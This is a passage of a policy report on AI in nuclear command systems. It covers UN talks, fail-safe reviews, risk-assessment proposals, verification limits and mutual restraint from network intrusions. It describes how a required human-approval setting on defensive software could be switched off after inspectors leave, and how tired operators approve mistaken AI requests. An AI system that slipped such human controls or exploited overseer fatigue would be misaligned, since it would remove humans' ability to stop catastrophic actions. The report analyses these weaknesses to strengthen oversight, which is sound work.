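Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether that session has produced a successor. Separately, the broader resolution led to an informal exchange in Geneva in June. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first UN gathering of its kind.

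Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement, which left open whether any measures would be legally binding. A program that isolates a sensor isn't a weapon, so rules on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't cover it.

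The most recent appeal came at a UN conference on 4 December, when the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned specifically about AI in nuclear command. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

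### Fail-safe reviews, risk assessments and standards

A government can check its own systems without a treaty. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic assessments of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

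Isabelle Williams argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is not sufficient, because leaders who rely on AI-generated assessments, or have too little time to do without them, may have little meaningful control. She also thinks AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews, namely that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

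Reviewers of defensive software could start by listing the links each program can cut and how long staff take to reconnect them. Experts describe the current use of AI in NC3 differently. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, simpler forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors, and Scharre and Depp mention AI in NC3 cybersecurity. These accounts may differ partly because the experts define AI and NC3 differently.

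The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a standard risk assessment for the United States. US Strategic Command, DARPA, the agency that maintains the warheads and two Pentagon policy offices would write it. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. They would measure how often a model presents false information as fact, and would simulate attacks on the system and its users. They would also test the operators in realistic conditions, such as when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal and has no members chosen for expertise in AI.

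The memo is mainly about AI for early warning and decision support, but its tests would also suit defensive software. Assessors could give rested and tired officers requests to cut a link, including some mistaken ones, and count how many of the mistaken requests each group approved. Suppose rested officers approved 5 per cent of them and tired officers 40 per cent. A rule requiring an officer's approval, even if it worked well in an ordinary test, would then give much less protection on the third night of a crisis.

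Su and colleagues want states to agree on principles of accountability, safety and reliability testing, backed by safety standards and oversight. They suggest that nuclear-armed states identify specific features of AI systems that they find destabilising, and start with goals they can reach soon. The ability to act inside foreign networks without human approval would be a good feature to include. Two governments might agree to rule it out even if they couldn't agree on what human control means.

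### Secrecy and verification

Independent reviewers would need access to some of a state's best-kept secrets. They would also need to understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations, and few people do. Williams writes that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Even a well-qualified team could not test everything. Shanahan says that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises are crucial but not enough.

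Secrecy also limits what governments can tell one another. If a state published its exact rules for isolating a relay station, attackers would know how to avoid triggering them or trigger them deliberately. The state would reveal much less by announcing that its software acts only on the state's own equipment. The UN resolution allows for this by asking states to publish their policies on human control and to share information about them voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security".

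Rivals cannot check whether such an announcement is true. Inspectors can count missile silos, which take months to build, but a state could show them a program that waits for human approval and then change that setting an hour after they left. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that countries may be unable to verify one another's human control over nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

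Some safeguards depend more on outside checks than others. A state that requires approval before its software cuts a nuclear communications link protects its own ability to send orders, so it has a reason to keep the rule even if nobody checks. A ban on hacking back partly protects the rival, so a government under attack would have more reason to break it secretly. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) identifies rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as the main limits on the UN approach. These limits are less of an obstacle to measures that a state would want for its own safety.

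### Staying out of other states' NC3

Nuclear-armed states could also reduce the need for faster defence by not breaking into one another's NC3. Acton, who studied how cyber operations could lead to inadvertent escalation, considers unilateral restraint and agreed norms the most workable ways to reduce that risk in the short term. Restraint would prevent some problems that better defence might not, such as spyware being discovered during a crisis or accidentally breaking a relay station.

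The wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives this idea some support because only teams with access to their neighbour's NC3 used nuclear weapons. A state that gave up such access would be less able to threaten its rival's forces, but it might also be less likely to overestimate what a cyberattack could achieve.

A state that gave up intrusions would also lose intelligence about its rival's forces and a possible way to stop some missiles before launch, which are the main reasons for breaking in. Governments might therefore prefer to ban sabotage and allow spying. But a state that found an intruder often could not tell which of the two it was facing, or whether its rival had broken the agreement. A ban on all intrusions would be much clearer, but governments would be more reluctant to accept it.

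States would also have to agree on which systems are off limits. A detailed list would help other attackers find targets, so states might name broad categories, such as missile-warning satellites and the links that carry launch orders. Entanglement, where nuclear and conventional forces share the same systems, makes even this difficult. A promise not to interfere with a shared satellite would also protect the enemy's conventional operations, so a state at war may be unwilling to keep it.

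Verifying the agreement would be difficult, but easier than verifying human control, because a state can search its own networks for planted programs. Suppose a state broke its promise by planting programs in five of its rival's systems, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of discovery within a year. The rival would have about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one. It might still blame the wrong country, and a third state might plant a program to make the agreement collapse. The two governments would therefore need a way to discuss a suspicious find before either responded.

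A state can practise some restraint without an agreement. For example, it could require its head of government to approve every operation inside a rival's NC3, including spying. That would go further than President Obama's 2012 directive, which might not have covered an operation that officers regarded as routine spying. The rival could not confirm that the rule existed, but it might discover fewer intrusions.
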